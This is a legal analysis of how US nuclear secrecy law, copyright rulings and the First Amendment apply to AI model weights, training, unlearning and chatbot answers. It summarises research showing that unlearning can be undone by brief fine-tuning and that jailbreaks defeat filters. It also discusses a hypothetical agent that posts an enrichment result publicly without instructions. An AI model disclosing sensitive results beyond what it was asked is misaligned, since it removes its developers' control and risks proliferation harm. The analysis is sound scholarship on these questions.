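Most government use of AI avoids this problem because the model reads classified text without being trained on it. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the process. When an analyst types a question, software searches a secure library for relevant documents and passes them to the model with the question. The model uses them to write an answer, and the secure systems often delete the session afterwards. The weights don't change, which anyone could confirm by comparing copies of the file from before and after the session.

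The legal consequences depend heavily on whether a model only processes a classified report or is trained on it. If it only processes the report, then the report, the answer and any temporary record of the conversation are classified matter, but the weights contain nothing new. If a developer trains the model on the report, the secret may be in the weights themselves, and deleting the conversation does not remove it. German also explains that intelligence officers dislike training because they rely on compartments, in which an analyst who works on Iraq cannot see reports on China. A library can withhold the China reports from that analyst, but a single set of weights trained on both has no such partition. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window". Access to Restricted Data likewise depends on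 a need to know.

The Los Alamos project is one of the reading cases. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install o1, or another model from the same series, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that about 15,000 scientists connected with the national laboratories would have access to OpenAI's models for work that included reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. OpenAI researchers with clearances would review some uses. The announcement described scientists using a finished model, which gives no reason to think that OpenAI's weights contain laboratory secrets. The deals described in Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) are likewise for using AI on classified systems.

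A laboratory could train a model on Restricted Data and keep the secrets in a separate file. Developers can leave a model's original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, which the program loads alongside them. If they trained only the adapter on Restricted Data, the adapter would be classified and the original weights would not. DOE already recommends a similar approach for reports, in which authors put the secret parts in a classified addendum so that the rest can circulate.

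### Whether a filter changes the status of the weights

Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open model might be born secret if nuclear information is embedded in the weights "in a way that can be retrieved publicly". If the developer of a closed model can stop it from communicating the secrets, they think perhaps only its outputs are secret. Their post discusses this in one paragraph.

The argument is attractive because it matches the danger. A developer can filter or withdraw a closed model but not an open one. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, notes that people who run open weights on their own machines need not share data with the developer, which limits monitoring for misuse.

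Zhang and Henderson's view does not work as an account of what the weights contain. A filter is usually a separate program that inspects questions and answers, so switching it off does not change the weights. Similarly, a classified report in a locked safe is still classified, because the lock affects only who can read it. Suppose a company runs a model behind a filter on Monday and publishes the same weights on Tuesday. On Zhang and Henderson's view, the weights were not secret on Monday and became secret on Tuesday because the company published them, which is close to the reverse of how secrecy normally works.

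If a filter could keep a model unclassified, the status of the weights would also depend on how good the filter is. Zhang and Henderson concede that safeguards added after training are "fairly porous". A new jailbreak would presumably make the model classified, and a software update would make it unclassified again, without any official taking part.

One can defend their view by treating the whole service as the relevant matter, since the public has access to the service and not to the weights, and a service with a perfect filter reveals no Restricted Data to its users. However, DOE's definition uses "contains" as well as "reveals", and the weights are a separate file that engineers can copy, move and lose. Employees can usually run them without the filter. On the more natural reading, open and closed weights with the same contents have the same status, and publication matters to whether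 anyone has broken the law by disclosing the secret.

Zhang and Henderson also raise the possibility that only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" would be secret, which would let a company guard a small part of the file and use the rest freely. But a fact is generally spread over many weights, each of which also helps with unrelated tasks. An official can black out a secret paragraph in a report so that a reader without clearance can see the rest, but nobody yet knows how to remove secret information from a large model with comparable confidence.

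### Two copyright rulings on what weights contain

No court has decided whether a model's weights contain Restricted Data, but in November 2025 two European courts reached different conclusions about whether weights contain copyrighted works.

The Munich regional court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. Simple prompts produced the lyrics in recognisable form, and the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the weights were therefore a reproduction of them. It did not matter that the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread over the weights, because a user could make them perceptible again with technical help.

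A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled mostly against Getty Images, a picture agency, in its case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that Stability AI had brought an infringing copy into the United Kingdom by offering the model there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not one because they did not store Getty's pictures and never had.

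The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The German judges had the lyrics in front of them as evidence that the model contained them, while the evidence in Smith's case was that the model stored no pictures. A court could accept both rulings and say that weights contain whatever people can extract from them in recognisable form, which is close to the test suggested above for Restricted Data. In a pre-publication report of May 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office took the similar view that copying a model's weights could infringe copyright if the model had memorised a substantial amount of protected expression. None of this is settled, since the Munich judgment was open to appeal and Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025.

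The London ruling is also a limited guide for developers because copyright is narrower than the protection DOE enforces. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts, so a model that restates a song's story in its own words has usually copied nothing. DOE protects the facts, so a perfect paraphrase would be as secret as the original, and weights can contain Restricted Data in many cases where they would contain no copy. Copyright also allows independent creation, so two poets who happen to write the same line have not infringed, but on the born-secret reading a physicist who rediscovers a secret still has Restricted Data.

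### What filtering and unlearning can remove

A developer can reduce the chance that its model's weights contain a secret by removing nuclear text before training. It can remove the whole subject of weapon design without knowing which pages are secret, though it would also lose a lot of harmless history and physics.

The best evidence on filtering comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. The filtered models did about as well as others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted learning the missing subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. When models had learned the subject and then received safety training, further training undid the safeguards much sooner. But the filtered models could still use dangerous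 information supplied in the prompt, so filtering does not protect against an agent with a search engine.

Anthropic researchers tried a similar method on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). The model's score on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. This is a useful reduction of about a third in the score above chance, but the model had not learned much to begin with. Neither experiment tested whether a much larger model could work out the missing facts from the physics left in its training data.

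A developer whose model already exists can try unlearning, which is further training meant to make the model lose particular information. A company in Case B would want this remedy, but so far it is unreliable. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) ran a test that bears directly on DOE's definition. After unlearning a set of facts, they retrained the model on some of those facts and then asked about the others. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy. The retraining had not mentioned the other facts, so most of them must still have been in the weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that 16 steps of further training could undo the best unlearning methods they tried.

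A model that has gone through unlearning may therefore reveal nothing in conversation and still contain the secret. Unlearning would at least reduce the danger from a closed model, but it would achieve little for an open one, because anyone can carry out the 16 steps.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, had better results by training a fresh model to imitate the treated one. Information that the treated model no longer displays mostly does not carry over. Their method was nearly as robust as retraining from scratch on filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation. That would still be very expensive for a large commercial model.

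If an official had marked the weights as Restricted Data, then even after successful unlearning, an authorised person in DOE would have to determine, based on classification guides, that they no longer contain or reveal it before the marking could be removed. That person could read every line of a paper document, but for weights would have to rely on a list of failed extraction attempts, and someone might later succeed with a better method. Case C has a simpler solution. The laboratory can keep a copy of the weights from before the classified training, destroy the trained version and use the old copy, which never contained the secret.

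## Who breaks the law when a model gives out Restricted Data

A model's answer can contain Restricted Data without anyone having committed a crime. Classification depends on the information, but the Act's offences depend on what a person did with it and on what that person intended, knew or had reason to believe. If a curious user got Restricted Data from a company that did not know its model could produce it, probably neither the user nor the company would have committed a crime.

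### The offences and their penalties

The main offences are in sections 2274 to 2277 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code. The Code numbers the Act's provisions differently, so section 224 of the Act is section 2274 of the Code. The penalties below are the maximums in each section, but for felonies a general federal sentencing law allows larger fines, up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for a company.

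| Section | Who can commit it | What they do | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a), communicating | Anyone with possession of, access to or control over the data | Communicate, transmit or disclose it to anyone, or attempt or conspire to | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Life in prison, $100,000 fine |
| 2274(b), communicating | The same | The same | Reason to believe that the data will be used for either purpose | Ten years, $50,000 fine |
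| 2275, receiving | Anyone | Acquire the data, or attempt or conspire to | Intent, as in 2274(a) | Life in prison, $100,000 fine |
| 2276, tampering | Anyone | Remove, conceal, alter or destroy documents or objects used in government-funded nuclear work, or in work with special nuclear material | Intent, as in 2274(a) | Life in prison, $20,000 fine |
| 2277, disclosure by insiders | Present and former federal employees, members of the armed forces, contractors, licensees and their employees | Knowingly communicate the data to an unauthorised person | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data and that the recipient is unauthorised | $12,500 fine |

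Under the Code, the offences of receiving and tampering with Restricted Data both require intent, although Zhang and Henderson's summary of the Act suggests that "reason to believe" is also enough. The intent requirement protects users, who mostly receive information.

Section 2277 covers the contractors of any federal agency, not only weapons laboratories, and a person can violate it without expecting any harm. Read literally, the phrase contractor "of an agency of the United States" includes an AI company that sells chatbot subscriptions to the Department of Agriculture. If one of the company's engineers suspects that a chatbot's answer is Restricted Data and forwards it to a colleague without a clearance, the engineer may have committed this offence, even if the colleague runs the company's safety team.

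Section 2274 lists a "model" among the things that can carry Restricted Data. Congress wrote the list in the 1950s and put the word between "plan" and "instrument", so it plainly means a physical model, such as a mock-up of a weapon. A prosecutor would not need that word to cover an AI model, because the list ends with "information".

Under the U.S. Code, only the Attorney General can bring a case under the Act, and must first advise the responsible agency. DOE can refer a developer to the FBI, but neither DOE nor a state can prosecute one under the Act. Prosecutors have ten years to bring a charge under sections 2274 to 2276.

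The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction under section 2280 against anyone who has violated the Act or its regulations, or "is about to". The government used this power against The Progressive, and would probably try it first if it acted against a developer. An injunction can stop a disclosure before it happens, and the government can largely avoid arguing about what the company believed in the past, because officials can tell the company what its model discloses and go to court the next day if the model is still running. Section 2280 also applies to regulations that carry no criminal penalty, which may include DOE's requirement that people submit matter for review before publishing it.

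Section 2273(a) of the U.S. Code also punishes wilful violation of any part of the Act that has no penalty of its own. The sentence is up to two years in prison, or up to twenty if the violator intended to injure the United States or help a foreign country. In Case D, if a company knew that its agent had made an enrichment discovery that section 151 required it to report, and deliberately let the deadline pass, it could face this charge without having told anyone the secret.

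### The developer and the cloud host

Suppose a company trains a model and runs it as a chatbot on computers rented from a cloud provider. A user asks about an enrichment process, and the answer includes a detail that is Restricted Data. No employee sees the conversation.

The company probably had the control that section 2274 requires. If the weights already contained the detail, the company had control before the user asked. If the model worked the detail out while answering, the company gained control when the text appeared on its servers, moments before the user saw it. The section applies to people who hold the data "lawfully or unlawfully" and sets no minimum time for holding it.

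The company's argument that it communicated nothing, because no employee chose the words or knew about them, would be weak. The company built the service to send answers, and its server sent this one. A bank whose computer mails a customer's statement to the wrong address has still disclosed the statement.

The company's better defence is that it lacked the required state of mind. Under section 2274(b), a prosecutor must show that the company had reason to believe "such data" would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It is hard to see how people could have reason to believe anything about the use of data that they do not know exists. A company's knowledge is normally that of its employees, and here no employee knew. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court held that similar words in the Espionage Act require the defendant to have acted in bad faith,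 and the company would ask for the same reading here.

Section 2277 expressly requires knowledge or reason to believe that the data is Restricted Data, and section 2274 does not. A prosecutor could argue that Congress left the requirement out of section 2274 on purpose, so that a developer who knew what the answer contained could be convicted without knowing that it was Restricted Data. Courts usually presume that defendants must know the facts that make their conduct criminal, so this argument might fail. But it would be risky for a company to rely on ignorance of DOE's guides once it knew that an answer was detailed, accurate and about enrichment.

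The company's legal position gets worse as it learns more. If its monitoring software flags the conversation and nobody looks, the company can still say that no person knew, although a prosecutor would ask why it ignored the flag. If an engineer reads the answer and recognises a serious technical detail, the company has knowledge of that data. If DOE then tells the company that the answer contains Restricted Data and that foreign programmes would want it, and the company leaves the chatbot unchanged, a jury could find that the company had "reason to believe" at the next disclosure, but not at the first. Even then, the prosecutor would have to show that the company had reason to believe someone "will" use the data harmfully, which would be easier for a chatbot with many anonymous foreign users than for one used by a single American laboratory.

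The cloud provider's computers also transmitted the answer, and the provider arguably had access to it. But a provider that only rents out machines usually does not read its customers' traffic and has even less reason than the developer to know about a particular answer. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for what others post, would not protect the provider because it does not limit federal criminal prosecutions. A provider that kept serving the model after a specific warning from DOE would be in much the same position as a warned developer.

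### The user

A student who asks the question out of curiosity commits no offence under section 2275, even if the answer contains Restricted Data, because she does not intend to injure the United States or help another country. The Act does not make it an offence simply to possess Restricted Data, but it gives her no right to keep it.

Someone who asks on behalf of a foreign weapons programme commits the offence when the answer arrives, and probably earlier, because section 2275 also covers attempts. The user may therefore be guilty even if the chatbot refused or gave a wrong answer. The user's intent is much easier to prove than the developer's if the conversation log includes the reason for asking.

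Users can also communicate Restricted Data themselves. If the student posts the answer on a public forum, she has disclosed it, and whether she has broken section 2274(b) depends on what she had reason to believe about its use. A cleared laboratory employee who pastes a classified paragraph into a commercial chatbot for a summary has communicated it to the company, which counts as a "person" under the Act. The employee knows the company's public service is not an authorised recipient, so section 2277 would apply whatever the model answered.

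One could argue that nobody communicates with the user in an ordinary conversation with a model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's text as something a person makes with a tool, not as the model's own speech. If the user is the author for criminal purposes too, she wrote the answer and nobody disclosed it to her. This argument works reasonably well when the user supplies the ideas and the model polishes them, but badly when she learns something she did not know, which is the only situation a secrecy law needs to address.

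### The publisher of open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a user downloads the file and generates the answer on her own computer, perhaps years later and without an internet connection. The developer has sent her only the file, so its liability depends mostly on what the file contained.

If the weights contain Restricted Data that a user can extract, publishing the weights transmits that data to everyone who downloads them. This is harder to argue for a model that can only work out the secret by reasoning. Section 2274 covers information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data, and a prosecutor might argue that "involving" is broad enough to cover such a model, but that reading would also cover physics textbooks.

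The relevant state of mind is the publisher's at the time of release. If DOE warns a company after its weights are on thousands of computers, the warning doesn't show what the company had reason to believe when it uploaded them. If the company leaves the file up after the warning, it is unclear whether each later download would be a new disclosure, but a prosecutor would certainly argue that it was.

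A prosecutor would therefore look closely at the tests the company ran before release. Suppose the company's experts found that the model accurately answered questions about a sensitive step in enrichment and recommended filtering the training text, but managers released the weights anyway. The managers would have known about a specific ability and known that anyone in the world could download the weights. This is probably the easiest case to bring against a developer under section 2274(b), although the government would still have to prove that the weights contained or involved Restricted Data.

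### An agent acting without instructions

In Case D, suppose the agent finishes its calculation and, without anyone asking, posts the result to a public website so that other software can check it. A prosecutor could consider charging an employee who did this knowingly, along with the company, but here no person decided to disclose anything.

An AI agent cannot itself commit the offence. The Act's definition of a person includes an "agent" of a company, but Congress used the word in its ordinary legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. Courts do not treat software as that kind of agent, and software cannot be imprisoned.

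The company is also hard to convict. Companies are criminally liable for their employees' crimes because the law attributes an employee's act and state of mind to the employer. A model's record of its reasoning may include why posting the result would be useful, but no court has treated such text as a guilty mind that can be attributed to a company. So when an agent makes a disclosure that would be criminal if a person made it, there may be no crime.

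That gap narrows if people at the company knew enough beforehand. If an agent had already posted confidential results twice, and engineers then gave it an enrichment problem and unrestricted internet access, a prosecutor could argue that they had reason to believe it would post its results again. The case would still be difficult, because carelessness about whether a disclosure will occur differs from having reason to believe that the data will harm the country. The Atomic Energy Act has no offence of negligent disclosure. The Espionage Act makes it a crime to lose national defence information through gross negligence, but only for people who lawfully hold it.

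### Whether public warnings show reason to believe

Zhang and Henderson think the required state of mind may be easier to prove than this analysis suggests. They note that Judge Warren seemed willing to infer "reason to believe" from the danger of the information. If the government showed that a model had brought sensitive nuclear ideas together for the first time, they think a court could similarly infer that its developer had reason to believe the result could injure the country. They add that the inference would be stronger if the developer had publicly warned of this risk, and they give Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as an example. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it had warned a year earlier that AI models might pose real risks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters within two to three years, and that it now thought those risks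 were substantially closer.

The most serious objection is that a general warning does not show knowledge of a particular disclosure. A bank that warns its customers about fraud has no reason to believe that any given transfer is fraudulent. Anthropic's statement covered several dangers, gave a period of years and described what models might do, whereas Section 2274(b) concerns particular data that "will be utilized" to cause harm. Zhang and Henderson's wording, that the information "could be injurious", is weaker than the statute's, as Warren's was.

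A developer could also use its warnings about nuclear misuse in its defence, because companies that issue them usually describe the filters and tests they have adopted to prevent it. A company that honestly thought its filters worked, even if they did not, had some reason to believe that users would not get the information. That argument would be weak if its engineers had regularly seen users defeat the filters.

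Another objection is that the rule would, in practice, punish candour. A company that tested its models and published the results would create evidence against itself, while a company that never looked could plead ignorance. Courts limit that defence by treating people who strongly suspect a fact and take steps to avoid confirming it as if they knew it. But a small developer that has never thought about nuclear weapons is not deliberately ignorant, and it would be safer in court than a larger one that had hired nuclear experts.

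This objection is a good reason for prosecutors to hold back and for Congress to protect companies that report problems. It is a weaker reason for a court to exclude the evidence, since juries see internal safety memos in other kinds of cases and companies still write them. A public statement that future models may be dangerous adds little to a prosecution, but a test report that names the topic on which a current model gives accurate, sensitive answers could add a great deal, whether or not the company publishes it.

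Zhang and Henderson conclude that there is "a high chance" of liability even when a model assembles its answer from public sources. That seems too confident for criminal liability, because they rely on a preliminary ruling in a civil case, but it is more plausible for an injunction. They also note that the Secretary of Energy could subpoena a developer to evaluate a model's outputs. The company might learn from a detailed subpoena where the problem was, which would make a later disclosure much harder to excuse.

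### How rarely prosecutors have used these sections

Counsel Stack's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a page in a legal database, lists ten court decisions related to section 2274. The list may be incomplete, and guilty pleas often leave no published decision, but the number is small for a law more than seventy years old. One decision concerns George Gessner, an Army deserter convicted in 1964 of giving nuclear secrets to Soviet agents. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1965 because investigators had coerced his confession.

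The largest known case under the Atomic Energy Act ended in a conviction under the Espionage Act. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who had copied nuclear weapons files onto portable tapes. BBC News' *Scientist faces nuclear charges* (1999) lists 59 charges: 29 for tampering with Restricted Data, 10 for receiving it and 20 under the Espionage Act. The Washington Post reported that the tampering charges appeared to be the first under the Atomic Energy Act's tampering section. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national defence information.

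Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh explained Lee's plea to the Senate in their *Statement for the Record* (2000). They said the main reason was to find out what had happened to the missing tapes, but they also described problems with a trial. The judge had ruled against the government under the Classified Information Procedures Act, the law on handling secrets in criminal trials, and his ruling would have exposed sensitive weapons information in open court. Lee admitted the copying but denied having the required intent. His experts claimed the material was already public, and the government would have had to disclose more secrets to prove them wrong.

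The last problem would be worse in a case about an AI model. A developer in Case A would show the jury its public training text and argue that the answer was already there. To rebut this, the government would have to identify the part that was not public. That would confirm it to everyone, as suing The Progressive did, when the model might have disclosed it to only one user.

Lee's case also shows how uncertain the status of unreviewed data can be. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report on suspected spying at the laboratories, describes the information as "not classified at the time", while Reno and Freeh said DOE had told them it was Secret Restricted Data. Both can be partly right, because many of the files carried a provisional label, "Protect as Restricted Data", which laboratories used for large volumes of unreviewed computer output. On the born-secret reading, the content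 was Restricted Data whatever the label. A developer's logs are also large volumes of unreviewed computer output, but they don't have even a provisional label.

More recent prosecutions under section 2274 succeeded, mostly because the defendants made their purposes obvious.

- Roy Lynn Oakley was a contract worker at a former enrichment plant in Tennessee. The Department of Justice's *Former Oak Ridge Bechtel Jacobs Employee Charged with Violating Atomic Energy Act* (2007) describes charges that he passed on pieces of enrichment equipment, which prosecutors treated as "appliances" incorporating Restricted Data. He had offered them to an undercover agent and tried to sell them to the French government, and he agreed to six years in prison, according to Fox News' *Ex-Janitor Pleads Guilty in Theft of Nuclear Parts*.
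- Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos physicist, gave weapons data to a man he believed was a Venezuelan official. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Sentencing Memorandum as to P.L. Mascheroni, January 12, 2015* (2015) reports that prosecutors first charged him with intent to help a foreign nation but accepted a plea to the lesser "reason to believe" offence, together with other charges. He received five years.
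- Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer, sold submarine reactor data to an undercover FBI agent, hiding one memory card in half a peanut butter sandwich. He and his wife, Diana, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to communicate Restricted Data. The Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Wife Sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses* gives their sentences as more than 19 and 21 years, well above the ten-year maximum for the "reason to believe" offence. The judge had rejected an earlier deal that would have given Diana three years, as Courthouse News reported.

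In all three cases the secrets came from government programmes, and the defendants got them through their own jobs or a spouse's. None of these prosecutions tested whether it is a crime to disclose Restricted Data that the defendant worked out for himself. A developer whose chatbot answers an anonymous question has no foreign buyer in mind, so the government would lack the evidence that made these cases easy.

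Prosecutors have some reasons to prefer the Espionage Act, although these convictions show that they do not always use it. Lee pleaded guilty to wilfully keeping national defence information without authority, an offence with no equivalent in the Atomic Energy Act. For disclosures of information that is not in a document or other object, the Espionage Act requires reason to believe that the information "could" be used to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, which is easier to prove than the Atomic Energy Act's "will". Prosecutors using the Espionage Act can also avoid arguing over the definition of Restricted Data.

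The preference might reverse in a case against an AI developer. Courts have generally limited national defence information to information that the government tries to keep secret. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), an appeal court overturned an espionage conviction because the defendant had gathered his facts about American aviation from lawful public sources. The Espionage Act therefore fits Case B, in which the government's own document leaked, much better than Case A. It hardly fits Case D, because the government cannot have been guarding a result it did not know. For information that a private company generated, prosecutors might have to rely on the Atomic Energy Act, with its "reason to believe" test, and on the born-secret reading, which no criminal court has endorsed.

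### The export rule that covers unclassified technology

A developer can also break the law by sharing nuclear technology that is not classified. DOE's export rule, Title 10, Part 810 of the Code of Federal Regulations, restricts Americans from helping to produce special nuclear material abroad without DOE's authorisation, even if they provide only technical information. DOE authorises much civilian reactor assistance to friendly countries in advance, but enrichment assistance needs specific permission for any country. The rule can also apply when a company shares technology with a foreign employee in the United States. It exempts publicly available information and the results of fundamental research, which covers most of what a chatbot repeats from its training text. The exemption less clearly covers a new combination of public facts, and it probably does not cover an agent's unpublished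 engineering result. A wilful violation of the section of the Act behind this rule carries up to ten years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone expected harm. In Case D, a company that sent its agent's enrichment result to a foreign customer could commit a crime even if the Secretary of Energy later decided that the result was not Restricted Data.

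## First Amendment limits on suppressing models and their answers

Even if the Act covers what a developer has done, the developer can argue that the First Amendment stops the government from suppressing its model. The Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, such as the order against The Progressive. How much this helps the developer depends on whether the government wants to suppress a research paper, source code, a model's weights or a model's answers.

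### What the government must show

The rule against prior restraints comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state law let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a prosecutor used it against the Saturday Press, which had accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck the law down 5–4, reasoning that the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent censorship before publication. It allowed for exceptions, such as stopping the publication of wartime troop movements, an example Judge Warren cited in the Progressive case.

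Prior restraints are also harsh because they limit the defenses a publisher can raise. A publisher who is prosecuted can argue that the law is unconstitutional, but one who disobeys an injunction usually can't, and a judge may punish the publisher for contempt even if a higher court later decides that the injunction was wrong.

In the Pentagon Papers case, six of the nine justices ruled for the newspapers, but their joint opinion said little more than that the government had not met its heavy burden, and each justice wrote separately. Justices Black and Douglas would hardly ever have allowed a restraint on the press. Justice Brennan required proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea, though he left open whether the government could suppress information that would "set in motion a nuclear holocaust". Lawyers usually rely on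 Justice Stewart's requirement that the damage from publication be sure, direct, immediate and irreparable, because the government would have won if he and Justice White had voted the other way. Mark and Scher, two AI policy researchers, mistakenly attribute his requirement to the whole Court.

A licensing system, in which people need official permission before they speak, is also a prior restraint, but courts will accept one that has safeguards. Mark and Scher list these safeguards as clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a burden of proof on the government. DOE's requirement that people submit potential Restricted Data for review before publishing it is a licensing system, and it would do badly by these criteria because the guides that set the standards are often classified and the Secretary has no deadline for deciding on private work.

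### Whether an order against a model would meet the test

If DOE discovered that a chatbot gives out a classified detail about enrichment and asked a court to stop it, the government could show irreparable harm fairly easily, because disclosure to a foreign engineer can't be undone. It would have much more trouble showing that the harm would "surely" follow and be "immediate". Somebody would first have to ask the question, recognise that the answer is correct, obtain the materials and spend years building a plant, and most of the chatbot's users will do none of this.

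The government would also have to show that the order would work. Justice White doubted in 1971 that an injunction could prevent much harm, because the newspapers had already published part of the material. An order against one company has the same weakness if an open-weight model gives the same answer. The government's case is stronger if only one model can produce the detail, but it would have to test other models to establish that.

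The scope of the order matters too. Warren blocked only the technical portions of Morland's article. A judge could similarly order a company to block answers on a narrow topic, but an order to withdraw the whole model would also suppress its help with homework, contracts and political speeches. That would be more like closing the Saturday Press than like Warren's order against The Progressive, and a court would probably reject it if a filter could block the prohibited answers.

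The government has already issued an order that took models out of use. According to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, on June 12, 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The concern was cybersecurity, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes a possible way to bypass safeguards on finding software vulnerabilities.

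A Harvard Law Review essay on the directive argues that Anthropic had a plausible defence in the export rules themselves, which exempt widely disseminated software. The essay links this exemption to First Amendment values. Anthropic did not sue. Its customer Legion LegalTech did, but MLex (2026) lists only claims that the government had exceeded its statutory powers. Anthropic, which had the more obvious speech claim, told The Next Web (2026) that it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. A company that sells to the government and needs its goodwill has much to lose by suing, so a nuclear order might never reach a court.

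### Published research

Mark and Scher call an order against publishing classified research a "classic" prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. They add that the government must enforce a classified label as well as apply it. That is true of an injunction, but the Act's criminal penalties could make an author withdraw a paper without any order.

They think that the First Amendment strongly protects academic research but may protect commercial research less. That distinction is doubtful for a scientific paper. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court protected companies that sold data on doctors' prescriptions, and treated creating and spreading information as speech. A company scientist who publishes a finding about reactor fuel has at least as strong a claim to protection.

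This helps the company in Case D. Whether or not the First Amendment protects an agent's log, an article that the company's engineers write about the result is human speech, just as it would be if they had used a calculator. The government would have to meet the full prior-restraint test to block the article, as it had to against Morland.

Case C is different because cleared staff have agreed to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review and gave the government his profits from a book he published without that review. A laboratory employee who published a paper on a model trained on Restricted Data would have a similarly weak First Amendment claim.

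### Source code

Source code is the program text that people write and read, and object code is the translation that a computer runs. The leading cases began with encryption in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export programs that scrambled messages.

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish his encryption program. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), Judge Patel of the Northern District of California held that the export licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. A divided appeals court agreed in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers used source code to explain and test ideas. It then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place.

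In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code even if most people cannot read it, just as it protects a musical score. It sent the case back to be decided under intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves an important interest and is not much broader than necessary. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court applied the same test to a program that unlocked DVDs and upheld the ban because Congress had targeted what the program did rather than anything it expressed.

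The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) has made these cases less useful to developers. Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to unlicensed residents. The court held in February that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use, so anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use is expressive. The company lost because its complaint gave too few facts about its files, and it had turned down a chance to add them.

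In April the Third Circuit refused to revisit its ruling upholding New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026). In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more".

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build models, because engineers write them as readable text and discuss them with one another. Their argument holds up fairly well under the Third Circuit's ruling, since a developer could easily show that researchers publish training code to explain their methods. But First Amendment protection doesn't guarantee immunity from prosecution. In *United States v. Alavi* (2008), which Mark and Scher cite, an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, and the judge let the prosecution continue.

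### Weights

Mark and Scher doubt that the First Amendment protects weights. They compare weights to object code because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers instruct a machine. They say the appeals court in Bernstein declined to protect object code, but this overstates the precedent. As the Third Circuit notes, the Bernstein court expressed "no opinion" on object code because the record contained nothing about its expressive uses. The Corley court treated object code as covered when one programmer uses it to communicate with another.

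Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as machine-readable instructions. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that no human writes weights or can read them. In this respect weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than object code, because a compiler produces object code from text that a person wrote, which preserves that person's choices, while weights have no readable original.

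These arguments work for a general safety rule but work badly when the government claims that the weights contain Restricted Data. To prove that claim, it must show that a person can get meaningful information out of the file, which makes it hard to argue that the file communicates nothing to anyone. The Corley court remarked that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same constitutional status as one in English, and weights that have memorised a report are a little like that novel.

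The government could avoid this difficulty by arguing that it objects to what the weights do, because an open-weight model gives expert help to anyone, whatever facts are stored in it. On that view, the government could regulate the model under intermediate scrutiny. But this is an argument for a new safety law rather than for an order under the Atomic Energy Act, which defines Restricted Data as a category of information. A court would find it hard to accept that an order based on that category had nothing to do with content.

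At least in the Third Circuit, a publisher of open weights would still have to satisfy that court's test. It could try to show that researchers download weights to study how models work and to check published claims. A company that released weights mainly so that customers could run a chatbot cheaply would have a weaker case.

### Answers

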